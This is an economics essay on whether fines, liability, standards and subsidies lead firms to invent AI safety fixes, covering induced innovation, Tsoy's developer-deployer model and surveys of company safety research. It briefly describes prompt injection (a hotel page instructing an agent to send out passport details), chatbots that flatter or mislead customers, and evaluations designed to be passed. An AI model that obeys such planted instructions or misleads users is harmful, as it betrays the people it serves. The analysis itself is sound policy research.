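# Do Regulation and Market Incentives Produce the Technical Fixes That Make AI Safer?

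## The claim and how to test it

Induced innovation is invention whose amount or direction responds to a change in prices, rules or demand. A lot of AI policy depends on it. Legislators who propose fines for unsafe AI systems, a duty to insure them or prizes for better safeguards usually hope to prompt new inventions as well as more careful use of today's tools. They expect that if unsafe AI costs companies more, or safe AI earns them more, someone will invent safety fixes, which are new techniques that lower the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Economists have argued about induced innovation for more than ninety years, but they have mostly considered wages and energy prices, and their arguments apply only partly to AI.

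### Hicks's hypothesis

The usual starting point is *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of John Hicks's 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*. Hicks, a British economist, wanted to know why inventions so often saved labour and so rarely saved capital. He argued that a change in their relative prices is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, so inventors had looked for ways to use fewer workers. The claim about AI safety is that costly accidents will likewise spur inventions that reduce accidents.

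Hicks called inventions that result from a price change "induced" and all others "autonomous". The distinction matters to policy-makers because a safety technique that appears a year after a law may have been developed without it. Hicks also allowed for induced inventions that would have been profitable even at the old prices, if anyone had known of them. Michael Porter later made a related claim about environmental regulation, that stricter rules can speed up innovation and raise productivity, though Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, calls its theoretical foundations unclear.

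Acemoglu's result gives reason not to take Hicks for granted. High wages make a labour-saving machine more attractive, but they also shrink the workforce that could use a new technology and cut the profits of the firms that would buy it. Scarce labour encourages technical advance if better technology lowers the marginal product of labour, meaning what one more worker adds to output, and discourages it if better technology raises that product, as most standard growth models assume. By analogy, a charge on AI harm makes a fix worth more for each use of a model, but it may also reduce the number of uses and the money left for research. Howes raises a simpler objection in *Inducing Ideas for Industrialisation*, asking whether an eighteenth-century potter who faced high wages would invent something or just complain and make do.

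### A travel agency's chatbot

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of several competing travel agencies that pay one company for access to its large language model and use it to answer customers. A large language model is an AI program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. A customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. The company that trained the general-purpose model is the developer, and each agency that builds the model into a service is a deployer.

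The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines most of the AI terms needed here. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers on examples until its outputs improve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, and further training pushes the model towards what they rate highly, for instance answers that send legal questions to a lawyer. Raters disagree and make mistakes, so RLHF does not guarantee good outputs. Interpretability is the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, for example to explain why a chatbot made up a refund policy. Misalignment is a model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. A misaligned chatbot might tell customers that every ticket is refundable because it learned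 from its ratings that they like good news.

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. It might search for hotels, pay for one and email the confirmation with little human supervision. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, causing it to act against its user's wishes. For example, a hotel's web page could contain invisible instructions to forward the customer's passport details.

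### Why the inventor collects only part of the benefit

Adoption, the use of a technique that already exists, is easy to mistake for invention. An agency that turns on a content filter someone else wrote is adopting a technique, while a laboratory that finds the first dependable way to stop an AI system from making up refund policies is inventing one. Both cost money and may reduce harm, but only invention is relevant to the claim. Hicks also distinguished between a price change bringing known methods into wider use and prompting people to search for new ones.

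Tsoy's model shows how the adoption of known safety methods can be confused with the invention of new ones. In the model, a firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty from accidents, N is the effective amount of safety-training data and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Firms invest in safety by gathering more data for known kinds of training. A prediction of higher safety spending is therefore a prediction of more adoption, and the model can't be used to predict whether anyone will invent a new method.

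An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim bears the harm, and nobody records it as a cost of making the product.

Inventions have the opposite problem, because some of the benefit goes to people other than the inventor. Suppose the developer finds a way to stop the bad legal advice, and a rival reads the paper and copies the method. The rival benefits without paying for the research, which economists call a knowledge spillover. Customers also benefit, because competition keeps the developer from charging what the method is worth to them. The appropriable share is the fraction of the benefit that the inventor keeps, as income or avoided cost. If the method prevents $100 million of harm a year and the developer gains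 $8 million in extra fees and avoided refunds (invented figures), the share is 8%.

The share of the benefit that innovators capture varies a great deal, and Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, hold that it is always less than the whole and sometimes very small. They were writing about pollution, where the polluter does not pay for the damage and the inventor of a cleaner process cannot keep all the gains. Clean technology is therefore "doubly underprovided by markets". The same two problems apply to fixes for AI harms to third parties.

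Money also can't produce a fix if the science is missing. Technical opportunity is how likely a given research effort is to solve the problem with current science, and Hicks remarked that in "the dark ages of science" inventions of every sort would be rare. Prompt injection is an example of a hard problem. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update published that November, records a decline in the success rate of such attacks. Yet Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the rate at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. Companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to want this solved, so technical difficulty is probably a large part of why it hasn't been.

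### The alignment tax

Even a fix that works may go unused if it makes the product worse. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. For example, safety training might make a model refuse more dangerous requests but get three fewer maths problems right out of a hundred. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research that found RLHF can make a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

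That survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" brings, which seems too strong. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a better definition for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The change in reasoning performance is Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) is the model's performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. Otherwise there is no tax. The tax then has to be measured, and measurements disagree. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training could lower reasoning accuracy, contradicting an earlier report that training on SafeChain, one of the same datasets, had raised scores on some benchmarks.

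The tax matters for policy because, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues, developers are more likely to implement a technique when it reduces general ability only slightly and is easy to add to existing training. Improving a known safeguard in these ways may therefore do as much good as inventing a new one.

### What each instrument changes

Tsoy defines a deployer's profit as its sales minus the costs of production, safety accidents, model access and its own safety work. The developer's profit is its access fees minus the costs of running the model and making it safer. Policies work by changing one or more of these amounts.

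| Instrument | Example | What changes in the firm's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge for each harmful incident, or customers who pay more for a safer model | Harm becomes a running cost, or safety adds to revenue |
| Standard | A minimum safety level that a model must reach before sale | A product below the level earns nothing; reaching it adds to costs |
| Liability | Compensation for a customer who relied on bad advice | The firm faces a possible payout after harm occurs |
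| Insurance and audit | A premium that depends on an auditor's findings | A regular premium replaces part of the uncertain payout, and safer practice can lower it |
| Reward | A grant, tax credit, prize or promise to buy | Research costs the firm less, or success brings in extra income |

Most of these incentives reward reducing harm, which doesn't always require inventing anything. A travel agency that faces a fine can take its chatbot offline, restrict it to opening hours and baggage rules, or buy a better filter. It can also pay the fine and carry on, like Howes's potter. Researching a new fix is another option, but it is often the slowest.

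### Four tests of "reliably"

One success story doesn't make an incentive reliable. It produces safety fixes reliably if, for the kind of problem at hand, a policy-maker can expect it to pass all four of these tests:

1. A technique appears. Wider use of an existing filter may spare people a lot of harm, but it does not count as invention.
2. The incentive caused it. In Hicks's terms, the invention has to be induced rather than autonomous, so someone must estimate what developers would have done without the policy.
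3. It reduces the harm in question. Better test scores are weak evidence of that. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which extra training to make models sound warm or empathetic also made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.
4. It arrives in time. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month and major laws typically take years, so a fix can come after the system that needed it is already in wide use.

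A policy can pass some of these and fail others. For example, a rule that rewards high scores on one safety test might well quickly produce a new technique for scoring high on that test.

### Who will pay for safety?

Optimists about markets argue that customers want products that work. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that competition to build the best code-writing assistant may produce more controllable AI, even if no one involved is thinking about safety. They also cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret, in which case a cap on model size would make safety harder to achieve. They use nuclear power as a warning. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light-water reactors, which even then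 did not look like the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Tsoy's theory partly supports the optimists, because competing deployers in his model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But the developer may spend too little, because it does not collect the full benefit. The code-assistant argument is a conjecture, and Bryan and Teodoridis do not oppose regulation as such.

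The argument for rules or liability starts with harm to people who are not customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who postpones a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Bryan and Teodoridis agree in part, arguing that without liability, firms will race to market because they are rewarded for being first and don't bear the consequences if the product proves dangerous. It is less clear whether the duty should fall on developers, deployers or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a market in which weak rules that bind only deployers can backfire, while suitable standards for both developers and deployers can leave both better off. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to that model's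 simplified costs and its lack of direct competition between deployers. In his model, a minimum safety level raises safety investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. These arguments are all theoretical, and they address how much firms invest in safety more than what they discover.

For some problems, neither customers nor courts may be enough. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that markets would supply the technology needed against catastrophic climate change, even if environmental policy sent the right signals about expected costs. Returns on the research are too uncertain, and much of its value lies in having the technology ready in case the worst happens, which firms can't easily turn into income. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a fix for a catastrophic AI failure, a risk that Tsoy's model deliberately leaves out. Bryan and Teodoridis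 suggest that some safety work may be easier to encourage outside the private sector, for instance in universities, though they add that academic incentives such as journals and grants can narrow what researchers study. Public money can pay for more attempts at a problem, but it can't guarantee that a solution is within reach.

### The order of judgement

People who hold these views often have different harms in mind, such as wrong advice to a paying customer, fake images of a stranger, or a disaster that has not happened yet. Anyone judging a proposed policy therefore does better to begin with the firm that would have to invent the fix than with whether an instrument such as liability "works". They can first estimate what a fix would be worth to the firm after rivals and customers have taken their share, then sort the safety problem by who already pays for a solution and how solvable it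 looks. The instrument's record, most of which comes from energy, cars, medical devices and medicines, is informative only after these steps. The estimate then has to be adjusted for competition, the speed of AI development, and harm that the firm never pays for. Once the policy is in force, someone has to check whether it led to a new technique and whether fewer people got hurt.

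## Working out what a fix is worth to the firm

Before it pays for research on a safety fix, a firm has to guess how much good the fix would do in total, how much of that good would reach its own accounts, and how likely the research is to succeed. A firm that cares only about money funds the project if

success probability × appropriable share × total value > cost of the research

In a hypothetical case, a dependable defence against prompt injection would be worth $1 billion to everyone who uses AI agents, and the developer would keep 5% of that. The research costs $20 million and has a 20% chance of working, so the developer's expected return is $10 million and it doesn't fund the research. If a new law makes the developer pay for some of its customers' losses, and this raises its share to 15%, the expected return rises to $30 million and the research goes ahead. But if the chance of success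 is only 2%, the expected return at a 15% share is $3 million, and the developer still doesn't fund it.

Increasing the developer's share alone cannot make that last project profitable. Even a developer that kept the whole billion would expect $20 million, which just covers the cost. The research would have to become cheaper or the problem easier, for instance through funding for the basic science. If the chance of success were 20%, any share above 10% would be enough. A legislator who overestimates the chance of success tenfold can therefore set the legal incentive correctly and still not get the fix.

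In most industries, firms probably capture only a small share of the value their innovations create. Nordhaus (2004) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. His estimate is an average for the whole economy and isn't specific to AI safety, but it suggests that a 5% share would not be unusually low. It also shows that firms can still have reason to fund research when their share is small, since a small part of a very large total can exceed the cost.

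The firm's alternatives also limit what a fix is worth. If a $5 million filter would remove most of a travel agency's fines, a better fix is worth only the $5 million plus the fines the filter would leave.

### Competing for the same researchers

The rule treats each project on its own, but projects compete for a developer's best researchers. A safety project that would more than pay for itself can still lose them to a more profitable capability project, such as teaching the model to write better code. The theory of directed technical change explains how profit steers research towards one kind of technology over another. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two effects. The price effect draws inventors towards whatever is scarce and therefore expensive, which is roughly Hicks's argument. The market-size effect draws them towards whatever is abundant, because more people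 will use the invention. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily buyers can replace one thing with the other.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied this to pollution. In their model, scientists choose each period between improving "clean" machines and improving "dirty" ones. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent for one period. The choice depends on the ratio of expected profits:

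Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

Here c stands for clean and d for dirty. Π is a scientist's expected profit and η is the probability of success, so the first term measures technical opportunity. The second term is the price effect, where p is the price of each sector's output and α measures how much machines contribute to production. With α at one third, a 10% higher price raises expected profit by about 15%. The third term is the market-size effect, where L is the number of workers who would use the machines. In the last term, A is the average quality of machines in the previous period. Scientists improve on existing machines, so improving the better machine is more profitable. This produces path dependence, in which a sector with an early lead attracts more research and its lead grows.

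The terms work in opposite directions, because a backward sector has higher prices but fewer workers. In the model's solution by Acemoglu and colleagues, the outcome depends on how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. For small advances the ratio is roughly (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)), where ε is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, the odds of success are equal and α is again one third. If the two are good substitutes (ε = 3), a scientist working on clean machines can expect about 40% of the profit from working on dirty ones. If they are complements, which people use together (ε = 0.5), the expected profit is about 26% higher for clean machines, and research moves to the clean sector without any help.

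In the first case, a subsidy has to raise clean profits by about 150% to move scientists to clean research. If the government waits until clean machines are only a quarter as good as dirty ones, the figure is over 500%. In this theory, delay therefore makes the subsidy more expensive and adds pollution in the meantime. The subsidy can be temporary, because scientists improve clean machines for profit once those machines are far enough ahead. With strong enough substitution (ε of at least 1.5 in this example), dirty production also stops growing in the long run. With weaker substitution, intervention has to be permanent. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a pollution tax with a research subsidy, because a tax high enough to both cut pollution and redirect research would distort the economy too much.

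A safety fix can be a substitute for today's AI or a complement to it. A new kind of model that is easier to control and competes with today's models is a substitute, and it starts far behind them. A defence against prompt injection is more like a complement, since better agents are hard to sell to people who can't trust them with a credit card. The analogy with pollution suggests that the market will support the second kind of fix much more than the first. But when clean and dirty production are complements in the pollution model, they grow together, and only an end to growth prevents disaster. Safer agents would likewise get more use, which would cause more of whatever harm the fix doesn't prevent.

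*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses the car as an example of path dependence. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. Scientists have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in significant numbers.

Gans doubts that governments should therefore always back the lagging technology. Nobody knows at first which technology is harmful, and in his model people find out only by using it. Say each of two technologies has a 40% chance of being harmful. If every industry uses the first for a period and nothing goes wrong, its probability of harm falls to zero, while the unused one stays at 40%. It can then make sense to put more research into the leading technology, even if it has known harms, until its benefits outweigh them. This argument depends heavily on the assumption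 that one period of full use would reveal any harm, which is reasonable for bad legal advice but much less so for a rare or slow failure.

### Two objections from the 1970s

Economists had almost abandoned the theory of induced innovation before Acemoglu took it up. In the 1960s they had modelled a firm as choosing from a fixed menu of possible inventions with a fixed research budget. Nordhaus, who later estimated innovators' profits, objected in 1973 that the models left out the most important part, which was where the menu came from and how this year's research changes what inventors can build on next year. Without that, the models couldn't really explain the path of technology.

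Directed technical change meets much of this objection. In this theory, scientists choose their work for profit, and each success raises the level of technology, A, that the next scientist builds on. But the economist still has to assume the probability of success, η. The theory can show what follows if safety research has a 2% chance of working, but it can't show whether 2% is the right figure.

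The other objection concerned evidence. By the late 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation, and people were citing them in policy debates. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and found them seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. Many defined "demand" so broadly that it included almost anything that might influence an inventor. Some picked their cases by outcome, which is a bad way to learn whether demand produces success because the sample leaves out unmet demands. Others left out basic research, or measured the spread of inventions when the question was where inventions come from.

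Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand was necessary for innovation but not sufficient, and they worried that governments that thought it sufficient would cut funding for basic research. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, a later review of the most influential work, confirmed that both technology and demand are sources of innovation, and added that firms need the competence to match one with the other. The decision rule already reflects this to some extent, because it multiplies probability by value, so a near-zero probability keeps the result small even when the value is high. Mowery and Rosenberg's warning about samples is harder to build into a formula. People who want to show that incentives produce safety fixes can easily collect the fixes that appeared and overlook those that would have been equally profitable but that nobody managed to invent.

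### Tsoy's model, step by step

Neither the decision rule nor directed technical change shows how money moves between the company that trains a model and the companies that use it. Tsoy's model of one developer and several competing deployers does, and events in it happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over its access fee.
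3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take it all.

Each party looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the steps in reverse.

In the last step, a deployer with a higher cost per sale earns less. That cost is again a + b/N^β, where more safety data N means fewer accidents. N combines the deployer's own data with the developer's general data, which fit each deployer's business less well. Tsoy writes N = k + n^ρ, where k is the deployer's data, n is the developer's, and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ were 0.5, the developer's 10,000 general examples would do as much for a travel agency as 100 of its own cancelled bookings.

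In the third step, the deployer keeps adding data until the last example costs as much as it saves. It stops when N reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k_m | The amount of effective safety data at which a deployer stops buying more |
| β | How quickly accidents fall as data increase |
| b | The penalty per sale from accidents that more data could prevent, before any extra safety training |
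| A | How much profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit |
| λ | The cost of collecting and training on one more example |

If the developer has already provided k_m or more, the deployer buys nothing. Otherwise it tops up the difference.

If β is 0.5 and a regulator doubles b by doubling the fine for each accident, the exponent 1/(1+β) is two thirds and investment rises by 59%, since 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. The part of the accident probability that data can reduce is proportional to 1/N^0.5, so it falls by about 21%. Deployers have fewer of these accidents but pay 59% more for them in total, because each one costs twice as much. To halve them, the regulator would have to multiply the fine by eight. A higher β would help, but doubling the fine wouldn't halve these accidents at any value of β. The accidents that even a perfectly trained model would have, which are included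 in a, would remain.

These figures apply only where k_m sets the level of investment. The response is weaker when the developer provides all the safety data. In that case, with β and ρ both at 0.5, doubling the penalty cuts the accident probability by about 13%.

Because b and λ enter as a ratio, halving the cost of data has the same effect on k_m as doubling the penalty. Deployers would much prefer a data subsidy, because it raises their profits while a penalty lowers them, but the public has to pay for the subsidy.

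### The developer's share

In Tsoy's setup, the developer pays nothing when a travel agency's chatbot misleads a customer, so it gains from safety only through the fee in step 2. Each deployer and the developer divide the gain from their own deal, taking the other deals as given. A safer model makes that gain larger. The developer's share depends on its bargaining power φ, a number between 0 and 1. With a flat subscription, it receives φ of the gain. If deployers pay per use, it receives less, because the fee raises the cost of every sale and discourages use. With five deployers selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and φ at one half, the developer's share is 50% under subscriptions and about 35% under per-use fees.

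This is an appropriable share, so the model can be used to price an invention, although Tsoy only considers buying more data. With β at 0.5, a training method that made every safety example count double would cut a deployer's combined bill for accidents and safety data by about 21%. If that bill came to $1 billion across all deployers (another invented figure), the method would be worth $206 million to them and $103 million to a developer with φ at one half. With a 10% chance of success, the developer can expect about $10 million, so it won't spend $15 million on the research. Doubling the accident penalty makes the method 59% more valuable, which raises the expected return to about $16 million, just enough to cover the research.

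That sum assumes the developer can keep the method to itself, and it overstates the developer's incentives in ordinary times. The developer bears the full cost of its safety data and has to spend the money before it bargains. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit that goes to its rivals. If ρ and φ are both 0.5 and deployers still buy some data of their own, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. Under per-use fees, it collects about an eighth.

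In this situation the deployers make up the shortfall themselves, so safety costs more but does not fall. A bigger worry is that the developer's investment does not depend on b, because its data only save deployers the expense of buying their own, and that saving is the same whatever an accident costs. A regulator could double the fine on travel agencies without changing how much the developer invests, even though the developer is the company best placed to invent a fix.

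With enough deployers, the developer provides all the data, because one investment then serves many customers. If the developer invests too little, safety now falls, although it is no longer certain to do so. In the five-deployer example with subscriptions, the developer invests less than would be best for sellers and customers together unless φ is above about 85%.

A government might respond by making the developer liable. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that moving part of an existing liability from deployers to the developer changes neither investment nor profits, because the developer raises its fees. Adding a new liability increases investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes everyone poorer and leaves less to spend on safety.

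### Why competition cuts both ways

Competing deployers invest heavily in safety because part of the reward is business taken from rivals, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. In the five-deployer example, with β at 0.5, each aims for about 2.4 times the safety data that would maximise joint profit. But competition also shrinks the profits at stake, so each deployer's target k_m falls by nearly half if the number of deployers rises from two to ten. The developer invests more as deployers are added, because the same data serves more customers. Total safety investment can therefore fall at first as deployers enter the market, then rise once the developer has taken over the investing.

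Making the products more alike also has an uneven effect. With five deployers, k_m falls by about a third as the products go from almost unrelated to fairly similar, then recovers slightly as they become nearly identical. The recovery is so small that, in this example, more similar products effectively mean less safety investment by deployers.

This model has only one developer, so it doesn't describe a race between developers. Tsoy argues in another appendix that adding more developers would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, as long as deployers find it costly to switch developers. Results can be quite different in race models, where being first to market is itself worth money.

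### How far to trust the numbers

Tsoy derives his results algebraically, and nobody has yet estimated β, ρ or φ for a real market. The 59% figure depends on accidents falling as a power of the amount of data. The direction of the effect is more robust, because Tsoy shows that the main results stay qualitatively the same under any cost curve that falls more and more slowly as data increase. He also assumes that the deployers are alike, and that AI saves them money without letting any of them drive the others out of business. The second assumption looks doubtful in a fast-moving industry.

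Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. Every regulation in the model comes with an audit that works and fines large enough to make firms comply. Real auditors miss violations, and a deployer that expects to pay half its fines will behave as if the fines were half as large. Tsoy also limits the model to smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, which leaves out catastrophic risk. A disaster that has never happened supplies no such data, and one large enough to bankrupt the firm would cost more than the firm could pay.

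The penalty b includes only the deployer's own losses from accidents, in reputation or fines. If the victim is a stranger with no claim against the deployer, and the press never finds out, b is close to zero and so is k_m, no matter how cheap the data is or how large the harm.

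## Sorting AI safety problems by who already pays for a solution

A legislator who has to vote on a bill next month can't wait for someone to estimate the parameters in Tsoy's model. A coarser method is to ask two questions about each safety problem:

1. Does a paying customer, or the developer itself, suffer from the problem?
2. Is there a technical opening, meaning a line of research that already reduces the problem or has a realistic chance of doing so?

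Whether a problem hurts customers is a rough proxy for the appropriable share (the part of a solution's value that its developer can capture), and whether research is going well is a rough proxy for the chance of success. If customers are hurt and research is going well, developers will probably work on the problem anyway, and a law will mostly speed them up. If customers are hurt but research is stuck, a fine adds pressure on developers who already want a solution, and funding basic science is likely to help more. Rules, liability and rewards can help most when research looks promising but the people harmed aren't customers, because these measures can give developers a financial incentive that the market doesn't. If the people harmed aren't customers and there is no promising idea, public research is about the only option.

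Customers also have to notice a problem before they will pay to fix it. A travel agency soon learns that its chatbot has been inventing refunds, because people ask for them. It may never learn that the chatbot agrees with whatever people tell it, and if they enjoy being agreed with, the agency might even prefer a chatbot that does this.

### What three developers chose to study

Developers' publications are some evidence of where they already see a reason to pay. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in the category that fits it best. It then considers a developer's incentives to do each kind of work: reputation with customers and possible recruits, current or expected regulation, and the usefulness of the research for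 improving the product. The last column below condenses this reasoning.

| Research area | Papers | Share | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful products |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect help with designing models; attracts technical staff |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Sales for higher-stakes uses |
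| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% | Little for now; some remedies would make agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | More dependable products, if the research works |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Help with privacy law; fewer embarrassing leaks |
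| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little, and some legal risk |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Agents that cooperate better, but little credit or blame |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | The option of using a model the developer doesn't fully trust |

The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that developers study what someone will pay for, but two of the other rows fit less well. A chatbot that made fewer false statements would be easier to sell, yet only three papers were on honest AI. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of this research was still very theoretical, so the number may be low because developers lacked a practical way to work on the problem. They also suspect that developers would keep useful results to themselves. Almost a quarter of the papers were on interpretability, even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic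 wrote most of these, which may have more to do with its values and history than with the market.

Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour and test remedies, as biologists do with mice. Developers have a reason to avoid this work even if they care about the results. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory is more likely to lose a negligence case if that danger later hurts someone. Advocates hope liability will lead companies to fund safety research, but it could therefore discourage research that reveals problems.

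Regulation can also distort research. Laws that require safety evaluations give developers a reason to invent them, but Delaney and colleagues warn that developers also have a reason to invent evaluations their models will pass. Outside firms that sell evaluations have a similar incentive if developers prefer to hire lenient evaluators.

### How good is the count?

Delaney and colleagues corrected their study once, after faulty code left out relevant papers, but the corrected version still has gaps. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised some of them in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. He estimated that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability output from the period. He also thought the human feedback category was far too broad, because it included almost any paper on later training that mentioned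 aligning something. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no matching keywords in their titles and no link on the company's website. He argued that adding them by hand would treat the three companies inconsistently.

The omissions Conmy listed don't change the ranking. There are seven, two of them blog posts. If all seven count as interpretability papers, that area's share rises from 24% to 30%, and human feedback's falls from 39% to 36%. The shares at the bottom of the table are much less reliable, because two or three missing papers could double one. Delaney and colleagues mention work on multi-agent safety that their search missed, including Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, so the 0% for that area is best read as "very little".

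Stein-Perlman adds that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality. Counting also leaves out research that developers never publish. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because a paper on how to defend a model can help people attack it.

### Did the neglected areas stay neglected?

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that three areas, which are model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, might progress slowly without outside support. They expected developers to do somewhat more on honest AI, unlearning, power-seeking and control. Safety by design means looking for kinds of AI that are safe by construction, for example because a mathematical proof guarantees limits on what they can do. This research takes years and doesn't improve the products developers are selling now. Governments can fill part of the gap,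 and by then the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to one version of it.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post questioned the prediction about control, asking why an area with no papers and little commercial appeal wasn't on the neglected list. But something close to control has since found customers. According to its July 2026 safety report on the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic offers a separate classifier in some products that blocks potentially dangerous actions by an AI agent before they take effect. Anthropic presents it as protection against outside attackers, but it might also stop a model that misbehaves without any attacker, so customers worried about security may be paying for part of a control system.

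Robustness research stayed popular, as Delaney and colleagues expected. In 2026 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote a large study of attacks on agents, a subject in which all three companies had an obvious commercial interest. It is harder to say whether the three neglected areas stayed neglected. A fair test would repeat the 2024 count with the same search and categories. A handful of prominent papers could not settle the question, because Delaney and colleagues predicted slow progress and allowed that Anthropic might continue with model organisms anyway.

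A larger count broadly matches theirs on where companies concentrate their research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. The companies mostly studied how to align models and test them before release.

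Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for risks that matter once people are using a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial errors, and copyright infringement. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, which they attribute mainly to commercial motives, along with a preoccupation with catastrophic risk. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 6% of papers from universities, which don't sell chatbots, matched. University researchers face a different obstacle, since the companies keep the records of how people use their products.

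The breakdown by topic is better evidence for the role of payers. The universities had a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, after adjusting for shared authorship. On misinformation they had 53 to the companies' 8, but on accuracy, which covers false statements and coding errors, the numbers were nearly equal, at 28 and 24. An inaccurate answer annoys the customer who paid for it, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. Medicine fits this pattern less well, because the universities led by 53 to 9 even though hospitals that buy AI have good reason to want it to work.

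These are small numbers from a keyword search, which would miss a paper that described the same risk in other words. Safeguards can also exist without many papers about them. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, though companies use both widely. But if companies develop safeguards in private, smaller firms can't copy them and outsiders can't check them.

None of the papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. Lawsuits against Character.ai, which offers chatbot companions, allege that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Companies may have a commercial incentive not to fix this, at least until they are sued, because users who can't stop talking to a chatbot are good customers.

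### RLHF: a safety technique that customers wanted

RLHF is the most encouraging case for the hope that safety research will pay for itself. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and Delaney and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Christiano and others. It is commercially valuable because it corrects a weakness of language models that have only learned to predict text. Such a model might respond to a question about cancelling a booking with three more questions about cancelling bookings, because questions often come in lists. RLHF trains the model further on people's ratings, which makes it much more likely to answer the customer's question.

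RLHF greatly reduced that failure. It also made chatbots less likely to insult people, produce hate speech or explain how to commit a crime. Developers had good reasons to care about all of these problems, since they would struggle to sell an unhelpful chatbot and would get bad press for an offensive one.

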